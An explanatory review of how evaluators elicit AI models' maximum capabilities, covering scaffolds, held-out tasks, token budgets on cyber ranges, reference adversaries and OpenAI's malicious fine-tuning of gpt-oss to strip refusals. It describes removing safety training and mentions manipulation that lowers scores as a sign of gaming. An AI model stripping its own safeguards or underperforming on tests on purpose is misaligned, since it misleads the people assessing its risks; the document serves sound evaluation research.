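| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it cannot make use of something it read earlier | Try to fix them during development, and accept those that remain in the final test |
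| Tradeoff: easy to fix for one task, but the fix may do harm elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget; the browser fails on certain websites | Treat them as spurious, or fix the main ones during development and accept the rest |

Telling the categories apart takes judgement. METR's test for a spurious habit is whether an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could notice and correct it. The mistakes should also consistently go in the same direction. A model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are probably has a bad habit that a little training would remove. If it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the difficulty, it may be poor at judging difficulty.

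The testers repeat this cycle until they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either all other major kinds of failure or the five most important ones. How much effort is enough depends on who the test is meant to represent, which a later section discusses.

METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month, but admits that it is labour-intensive. Testers can also sort failures wrongly, underestimating the model if they count a fixable failure as real and overestimating it if they excuse a real failure as fixable. METR later applied the categories to 152 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4o.

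Easily fixable failures also occur in government tests. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the AI Security Institute systematically analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own tests and found refusals and faulty tool use. Many such transcripts run to dozens of pages, so nobody can read them all closely. The International Network suggests searching them for typical refusal phrases, or having a language model scan them and comparing a sample of its judgements with people's.

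A model's latest score is a poor estimate of its maximum when scores are still rising quickly with each improvement to its scaffold. In 2024, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models trained to reason at length before they answer. On METR's tests of autonomy and AI research, neither did better than the best public model it had already evaluated. But METR could not confidently set an upper bound on what they could do, because a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

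### Why the final test needs new tasks

Keeping the best of many setups inflates the score by luck, and an example shows by how much. Suppose testers write 20 scaffolds for one model and try each on the same 25 tasks. In truth the scaffolds are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any task. Their scores will still differ by luck. The standard deviation of one scaffold's score, which measures its typical distance from 50%, is:

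√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value. The top-scoring scaffold will therefore score roughly 69% on average, although it is no better than the others. The chance that at least one scaffold scores 60% or more is about 99%.

This effect, called selection bias, grows with the number of setups and shrinks with the number of tasks. The best of 100 scaffolds would appear to score about 75%, compared with only about 57% for the best of 20 scaffolds tested on 200 tasks. The effect is usually weaker in practice because different scaffolds tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, so luck accounts for less of the difference between their scores. But testers also write fixes for the failures they have seen, and those fixes may not work on other tasks.

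On held-out tasks, which the testers have not used for any of their choices, the best scaffold in the example would score 50% on average. The International Network calls the failure to keep such tasks separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends dividing the tasks into three groups:

1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things out by hand.
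2. A tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set of 20–30%, used only for the final result.

The Network wrote this mainly for automated question-and-answer tests, but it thinks many of the practices apply to agents too. It also stresses that the number of tasks used for tuning matters more than their percentage of the total, so testers with a very large collection can reserve a larger share for the final test.

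A small evaluation set makes the measurement less precise. If testers tune on 75 of their 100 tasks and keep 25 for the final measurement, the result is unbiased, but a model with a true score of 50% could easily get 40% or 60%. Hard agent tasks are expensive to build, and METR has acknowledged having only a small number. Testers with few tasks may therefore have to choose between tuning well and measuring precisely.

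### How the two guides differ

METR's testers develop their setup on one set of tasks and then run it on another. They also read the failures in the final run and may correct for spurious ones, which a strict division between the two sets would forbid. They may fix the problem and repeat the task, correct the model's mistake by hand and let it continue, or count the run as a success. Most failures that they judge to be real must still count as failures.

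The argument for these repairs is that a failure caused by a bug that cuts off the instructions is not evidence of what the model can do, and that fixing such a bug would help on almost any task. METR wants to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without making evaluators do all the work first. But testers who decide which failures to excuse after seeing them can influence the result. METR guards only against manipulation that lowers the score. Developers must not use these decisions to reduce it, and a significant fall is a sign of gaming. The final figure is therefore deliberately generous. Testers could publish the scores from before and after the repairs to show how much these decisions affected the result.

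| | METR | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Estimate what a model could do with moderate further work, for a judgement of risk | Make experiments reproducible and comparable across research teams |
| Fine-tuning | At least a basic amount | Not among the five techniques in its summary |
| Test tasks | Separate from development tasks, but testers repair spurious failures | Separate from tuning tasks, with no leakage of data between them |
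| Result | A report on every imperfect run, with a declaration by the researchers | Shared records of what worked and what did not |

In METR's declaration, the researchers state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and do not expect another team to do much better. METR does not ask them to prove that no such way exists, since a team that tried 100 strategies might find one within a week. Ideally, a second team would check the declaration by trying to beat the first team's score.

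METR also lists warning signs. An agent that fails easy tasks probably needs better elicitation. If it occasionally solves very hard tasks, it may be guessing. Very different scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean the instructions are ambiguous or the software sometimes crashes. If the agent does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the testers may have adapted it too closely to the development tasks, which is called overfitting. Overfitting can make an agent worse at other tasks, so METR recommends also trying a less adapted version.

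UK AISI thinks elicitation could also be a way to forecast using few resources, because what a model can do today with elaborate help may indicate what later models will do.

### How much elicitation adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a common unit in which to compare such improvements. A gain of 10 percentage points in mathematics is hard to compare with the same gain in general knowledge. They therefore calculated how much more computation a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement:

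compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the amount that would have produced the same score without the enhancement. For example, Toolformer is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much computation. The gain was therefore more than 20.

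| Enhancement | Type of test | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Answering questions | More than 13 | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Language understanding | More than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Programming | More than 10 | About 80 times |
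| Another model selects the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | More than 26 | 200 times |

Most of the enhancements had a gain of more than 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training. This matters for safety because many organisations that can't afford to train a leading model can afford to enhance one.

Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers instead of running experiments, and they do not have high confidence in the individual estimates. Many of the gains apply only to a narrow kind of task, whereas more training improves a model in general. Researchers are also more likely to publish techniques that work, so a tester who tries a new technique should probably expect a smaller gain. UK AISI's protocol mentions gains equivalent to five to twenty times more training computation, but this figure may well come from the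 same survey, so it should not count as independent support.

In 2024, METR measured the effects of elicitation on new tasks that it had not used to improve its scaffolds. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that METR's work showed the choice of elicitation making much more difference than the choice of model version on certain agent tasks. METR cautioned that the tasks might have been too closely matched to the ability of the best GPT-4 agents, in which case enhancements would turn many near misses into successes and look more effective than they are in general.

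All these figures describe models from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since trained models to reason at length and use tools, so some of the old enhancements are now built into the model. Telling such a model to think step by step probably helps little, though a poor scaffold can still worsen an agent's performance.

Gringras and Salahshoor roughly estimate how much nine successive downgrades, such as an older model, a weaker scaffold and no tools, would lower a newer model's score. They start from the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and end at 9.9%, about an eighth of the original score. By their estimate, the weaker scaffold leaves 53% of the previous step's score, and removing tools leaves 69%.

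This calculation does not show how much a scaffold adds to a 2026 model. The scaffold step also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the tools step replaces Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. Six of the nine factors are estimates from the nearest available comparisons, and Gringras and Salahshoor present the whole calculation as an illustration. For a clean measurement, evaluators would run one current model on the same held-out tasks with different scaffolds, and with and without fine-tuning.

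### Old models and missing details in academic studies

*Frontier Lag* mainly examines how far published research falls behind the best available models. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to search 112,303 records of papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available when the paper's researchers ran their tests.

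They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on it. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best available, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This gap was growing by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the best model in a paper was still most often GPT-4o, from 2024.

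The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not give the date of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing was 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model they could score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Other assumptions about the delay gave medians between 3.83 and 14.84 points. The models were behind in all of these estimates, but perhaps by much less than the main figure.

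The audit also examined what papers disclose about their methods, using the full text where it was available. Of the papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Of those that tested models able to use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had access to any. Only 1.2% gave all the relevant details of the setup. These figures don't prove that elicitation was weak, since some researchers may have used good tools without mentioning them. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't repeat any of the studies with better models to see whether the conclusions would change.

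Readers may use these papers to judge what AI can do, though most are not dangerous capability evaluations. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the particular models tested. When a policymaker reads that "AI" fails at a task, the result may come from an outdated model that had no tools and only one attempt.

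## How much does the computing budget of a test change the result?

Even with a good scaffold, testers can underestimate a model by stopping it too early. Agent tests limit tokens, steps, time or money, and testers usually count a run that reaches the limit as a failure. The score then doesn't distinguish tasks the model couldn't do from tasks it could have finished with a larger budget.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in a set of hacking exercises when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. Each of these tasks would take an expert about eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did not always solve the sixth, but it succeeded on every attempt once the institute removed the token limit.

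An agent can use millions of tokens quickly because the scaffold sends the record of the agent's work back to the model at every step. If that record averages 100,000 tokens and the testers count everything the model reads, a budget of 2.5 million tokens allows only about 25 steps.

Published results often don't state the token or time limit used in the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 sources, including developers' system cards and public leaderboards, that report scores on the benchmarks it studied. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit.

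### Helping an agent use a larger budget

A higher computing limit helps little if the agent's record outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, or if the agent must stop after its first answer. Context compaction shortens the record by replacing its older part with a summary that the model writes. Repeated submission lets the agent keep working after it submits an answer, either to improve that answer or to try something else.

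McFadyen and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, combined three interventions:

1. *Larger budgets.* Each run could use between 5 and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.
2. *Context compaction.* In the main experiment, the model summarised its earlier work whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens.
3. *Repeated submission.* The agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. A run ended early if another model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent.

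The main experiment covered six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of those runs, it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct, and in the other five, only that the answer had been saved. The researchers added results that UK AISI had already collected on two cyber tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

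| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Limit in the study | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Where the curves flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Within the usual budget for all six models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Beyond the usual budget for most models; a few were still improving at the limit |
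| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Earlier for the two oldest models; newer ones were mostly still improving at the limit |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models were still improving at the limit |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
| 71 hacking exercises | Not compared | 50 million | Not compared | All ten models were still improving at the limit |
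| The Last Ones (a network attack) | Not compared | 100 million | Not compared | Three of five models were still improving at the limit |

McFadyen and colleagues called a curve flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling of the budget.

The gains in software engineering are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of that improvement occurs at budgets below the upper end of the usual range. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than the others because it is based on only 12 public problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data.

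The newer models reliably solved more tasks than the older ones on all six benchmarks that the researchers analysed task by task, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Most of the progress therefore came from solving harder tasks more consistently with a large budget, so a test with a small budget can miss much of it.

The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with the budget split.

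### Why extra computation helps on some tasks

A likely explanation is that extra tokens help an agent that can check its own work, for example by running a program, seeing that it fails and fixing it. In HealthBench, the models had no tools, and nothing in the task indicated whether their medical advice was good. A judge model marked the answers against criteria written by physicians.

The experiment does not prove this explanation. The models had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam either, yet they gained almost 12 points there. The gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were correct and 8.3 when they were not, so feedback accounts for some of it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, but less so for open-ended scientific questions.

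On HealthBench, repeated submission raised the share of runs with a good answer by about 14 percentage points, nearly all of it within the first three submissions. Some of the gain may be luck, because the judge's marks often differed from those of two stronger judge models, by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because as many are too high as too low. But they counted the best submission in each run, which favours submissions that the judge marked too high.

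The same rule affects the other benchmarks, because a run counted as successful once the model gave a correct answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. An attacker who cannot recognise the correct answer would have a success rate closer to these lower figures.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

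UK AISI also compared how long a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any tested agent used to solve it. It had data on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking exercises. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. If an hour-long task needs 2 million tokens, a 20-hour task would need between 16 and 40 million. A limit of 10 million would be ample for the first task but make the second impossible.

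The formula is only a rough guide. Individual tasks vary a lot, and UK AISI has yet to publish the full analysis. By the formula, a task 60 times as long should need 18 to 60 times as many tokens, but UK AISI's own round figures are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a minute and millions for one that takes an hour, which is about a thousand times as many. The comparison also leaves out tasks that no agent solved within its budget. If those tasks need the most tokens, the true relationship is steeper.

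A token limit mostly affects long tasks, so it lowers estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. UK AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest exercise in the set was 12 hours in May 2026. The larger budget also makes progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

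UK AISI nevertheless keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress over time, because without a limit the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the limit understates what these models can do.

### The AISI and Irregular study

In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that the newest models benefit from larger computing budgets. Older agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly raised the cost, and a small budget was a reasonable way to save money.

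UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, each tested models from November 2025 and earlier on some of their own private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps, and both used a form of context compaction. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by 50 million.

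In UK AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. The institute gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add a little over 5 percentage points. A safety decision based on the 5% figure could be wrong even if the test was otherwise sound.

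Each run was fairly cheap. UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while Irregular's ranged from less than $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Repeated runs make testing expensive. At $10 per run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 10% of runs succeed with a limit of $2, 50% with a limit of $6 and 55% with a limit of $15. If every run uses its whole budget, a success costs $20 at the $2 limit, $12 at the $6 limit and about $27 at the $15 limit. The $6 limit is the most economical, so an attacker would do better to repeat the $6 run than to pay for the $15 one.

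This method works less well for finding a model's maximum capability. The most efficient token limit per run for a set of tasks may be too low for the hardest ones, which may also be the most dangerous. If a task needs 30 million tokens, repeated runs of 10 million would never succeed.

The study's samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and UK AISI could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. UK AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may stop at high budgets for some software engineering tasks.

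### The Last Ones

UK AISI's best-known test of long attacks is The Last Ones, a simulated company network with around 20 machines, according to The Decoder. The agent starts without passwords and must explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally take data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

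UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution in April 2026. Each model below had 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 (2 in UK AISI's first report) | Not given |
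| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | Not given |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could be due to chance. But the later version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The effect of the budget differed greatly between models. According to The Decoder, the performance of older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early, while that of the newest models rose steeply after 1 million tokens. In April, UK AISI said that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and that it expected further gains from larger budgets. However, the test network had no defenders and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results apply mainly to small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

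In December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no planted route for an attack. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

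GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on UK AISI's hardened cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 per run. If UK AISI had stopped each run at 50 million tokens, at least six of the 12 successes would have counted as failures. The test had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended.

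### Reporting a curve

A better report gives the success rate at many budgets. Testers can get this from a single set of long runs by recording how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. They can then plot the share of runs that had succeeded by each token count. For each token budget B, this curve gives a lower bound on the maximum capability C(B) defined earlier, using one particular scaffold.

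The high-budget end of the curve indicates what a well-funded group could do, and the low-budget end indicates what someone with very little money could do. Token prices tend to fall, so a result that only a well-funded group can afford this year may soon be affordable to many more people. A developer with the whole curve can reassess the risk as prices fall, without repeating the test.

Cutting long runs short may slightly underestimate performance at low budgets, since an agent that knew it had few tokens might work differently. Testers can check this by doing some runs with a low token limit from the start.

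McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers also report how many answers an agent could submit, what feedback it received, and how they divided the budget between long runs and repeated runs. When comparing an old model with a new one, testers should use the same wide range of budgets for both. Otherwise, part of the apparent progress may come from a larger budget, or a small budget may hide real progress.

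### Extending the curve and interpreting a plateau

Long runs are expensive, so testers would like to predict their results from shorter ones. One way is to assume that the steady gain per doubling continues. UK AISI's hypothetical model, with a 30% success rate at 50 million tokens, would then reach 50% at about 660 million. The trend may not hold that far, since 660 million tokens is 13 times the largest budget in the study, and it must slow down at some point because success cannot exceed 100%.

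A model's score may also stop rising sooner than testers expect. UK AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version's curve flattened before that point, at an average score that was high but below the maximum. Older models' curves are also a poor guide to newer models, which gain more from extra tokens. UK AISI is working on forecasting methods. Testers could check such a method by using only the first 10 million tokens of their long runs to predict the results at 50 million, though an accurate prediction at 50 million would not guarantee one at 500 million.

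Short runs may give no basis for extrapolating to longer runs on a single hard task. UK AISI's agents solved 8% of tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, so runs limited to 10 million tokens would have shown a success rate of zero on those tasks.

A flat curve can be just as misleading. On HealthBench, the limit was 10 million tokens, but every run without feedback ended early under a rule that stopped runs when the model kept submitting equivalent answers. The curve is therefore weak evidence of what a better scaffold could achieve with that many tokens. The same rule ended at least 92% of the runs without feedback on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback used the whole budget.

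A plateau is better evidence of a limit when the agent keeps trying new approaches and no cap on steps or time stops it first. The evidence is stronger still if other scaffolds and other ways of dividing the budget give no improvement. Testers should also look at individual tasks, because the average may barely rise while one dangerous task becomes possible. UK AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

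## Whose effort should the test match?

Testers can always try one more scaffold or one more round of training, so elicitation has no natural end. They need a reference adversary, meaning the attacker whose skill and resources they try to match. A few weeks of prompting may be enough to match a lone amateur, but it won't be enough to match a foreign intelligence service.

### Testers as stand-ins for attackers

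In his essay for Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer calls this approach human-bounding elicitation. The developer uses a test team to stand in for the people who might misuse a model, and the team must be at least as dangerous as they are. If the team can't reach a dangerous score, the people who might misuse the model shouldn't be able to either.

Whether this inference holds depends on how the testers' labour and skills compare with those of the people they stand in for. Clymer imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. He thinks the contractors would outnumber the likely pool of such terrorists, and that each would probably be more skilled. They would be less capable than all the world's open-source developers combined, but they could read the same published research as the terrorists, so a newly published scaffold would help both groups.

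The comparison between the contractors and the terrorists is only valid for a while, because a scaffold published next year could help the terrorists after the contractors have finished their work. Clymer doubts that a developer could ever assemble a team to represent the whole machine-learning research community. Headcount can also be misleading, because a single attacker with rare expertise might succeed where 100 generalists fail.

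### How attackers differ

RAND, a US research organisation, sorted attackers who might steal the weights of AI models into five tiers, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The table applies these ideas to three typical attackers. A hosted model is one whose weights stay on the developer's servers.

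| | Lone amateur | Organised criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Writes prompts in an ordinary chat window | Builds software around models; may include professional hackers | Employs specialists in AI and in the harmful field |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | Over $10 million |
| Compute | A chatbot subscription | Enough to fine-tune an open model | Possibly enough to train a leading model |
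| Access to a hosted model's weights | Almost none | Might steal them from a poorly secured company | Can use methods of theft that are beyond most criminals |

Real attackers don't always fit these types. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, spent the equivalent of about $69 million on making the nerve agent sarin, while nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. Zhang also gives the example of a radicalised microbiology graduate who has almost no money and little skill with AI, but months to spare and access to a university laboratory. This person already knows the biology, so a test of biological knowledge would reveal little about how much a model could help them. Zhang suggests testing the model's help with planning instead, with scientists as participants. Testers can also give the model hints for any step the attacker could do alone,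 so that it doesn't get stuck there.

Developers' safety policies are often vague about the attacker whose effort a test should match. Zhang looked at the published policies of 12 developers in April 2026. Magic, a coding company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't describe the attacker at all. Without a description, testers have no principled way to decide whether to report the chance of success in five attempts or in 100.

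Microsoft's policy calls for elicitation to reflect the resources available to attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that wording 75% on this criterion and recommends more detail on those resources and on how much computation the company uses for fine-tuning.

### Matching attackers or outdoing them

Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, want testers to find the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of effort. They see no clear point at which elicitation is complete, since further improvement is always possible. A cautious developer could put in more effort than any likely attacker, after adjusting for the quality of that effort, but Shah and colleagues consider this "likely too conservative" and a poor use of resources. They leave open how much effort is right.

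The opposing view is that evaluators should always have some advantage over attackers, such as access to a helpful-only model or the ability to fine-tune. A small test team can't match the hours that thousands of people may spend on a model after its release, so it needs better access to compensate.

METR takes a middle position in its example protocol for testing autonomy. If a developer's team can't greatly improve a model's performance in a month, METR regards this as moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress in AI agents may later make such gains easy.

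These positions are closer than they look, because Shah and colleagues also want testers to use models with no safeguards suppressing their capabilities. A developer can usually provide better access easily, since removing refusals takes little training, but outspending a state would be extremely expensive. It seems reasonable to insist on better access and to reserve spending on that scale for decisions that the developer can't reverse.

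### Why open weights change the answer

Publishing a model's weights is such a decision. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the copies or monitor their use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that attackers can fine-tune such a model for harmful purposes, undo its safety training or delete the code that blocks misuse. Some models resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that running that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

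With a hosted model, a developer can often assume that amateurs will never have the weights. Google DeepMind argues in its policy, as Zhang quotes it, that the people who would benefit most from help with biological or chemical weapons are unlikely to be capable of stealing the weights. With an open model, amateurs have the weights from the first day. They don't need to know how to fine-tune, because one skilled person can publish a version that never refuses and everyone else can download it. The reference adversary for an open-weight model should therefore be at least as capable as the most capable person likely to modify it and share the result.

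According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers should consider the whole range of modified versions that might follow a release, including those that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with other models. Developers also need to test the worst case under hostile fine-tuning before release.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI carried out such a test before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what it could do once someone had retrained it.

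Their reference adversary has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computation. This attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch but can train an existing one much further. To represent the attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own most effective methods of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. They call the procedure malicious fine-tuning, and it had three parts:

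1. *Removing refusals.* They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities did not suffer.
2. *Biology.* They trained the model to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they created extra exercises for this.
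3. *Cybersecurity.* They trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", a capability threshold in its safety policy. A model reaches High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

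#### Biology results

Malicious fine-tuning improved the model's biology scores substantially, partly because it stopped refusing.

| Test | Result after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | Rose from 0%, because the released model refused, to above the expert baseline of about 20%; similar to the other open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point above o3; similar to Kimi K2 |
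| Finding errors in published protocols | Below o3 and the expert baseline of 54%; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Below o3; significantly above the other open models |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Having several copies of the model vote on each answer did not raise its score on the multiple-choice test of practical know-how.

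#### Cybersecurity results

The cyber training had little effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints.

The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing gave it useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

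Wallace and colleagues also estimated what persistence could achieve. They used a version of the pass@k formula that allows for attempts failing for the same reasons:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

This is the usual formula for independent attempts when α is 1, and each extra attempt adds less when α is below 1. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That may be feasible for a well-funded attacker whose failures go unnoticed.

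#### The release decision

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests. The company then published the weights, and later applied the same finding to gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss, because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data when training them.

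### Objections to the study

METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods before the release. OpenAI restricted the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR signed a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR regards five of the six it considered most urgent as implemented.

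The sixth was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't check how close either model was to the thresholds.

The choice of adversary is also open to dispute. A seven-figure budget limit excludes many states, which could spend more. It also excludes a case METR raises, in which a biology start-up extensively retrains the model for legitimate reasons and publishes the new weights. Criminals could then start from a much more capable model without paying for the training.

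Even for the chosen adversary, the researchers may not have drawn out the most a system could do. They acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and the cyber exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The cyber result looks especially fragile because a better scaffold can sometimes keep a system from giving up too soon or mishandling time limits.

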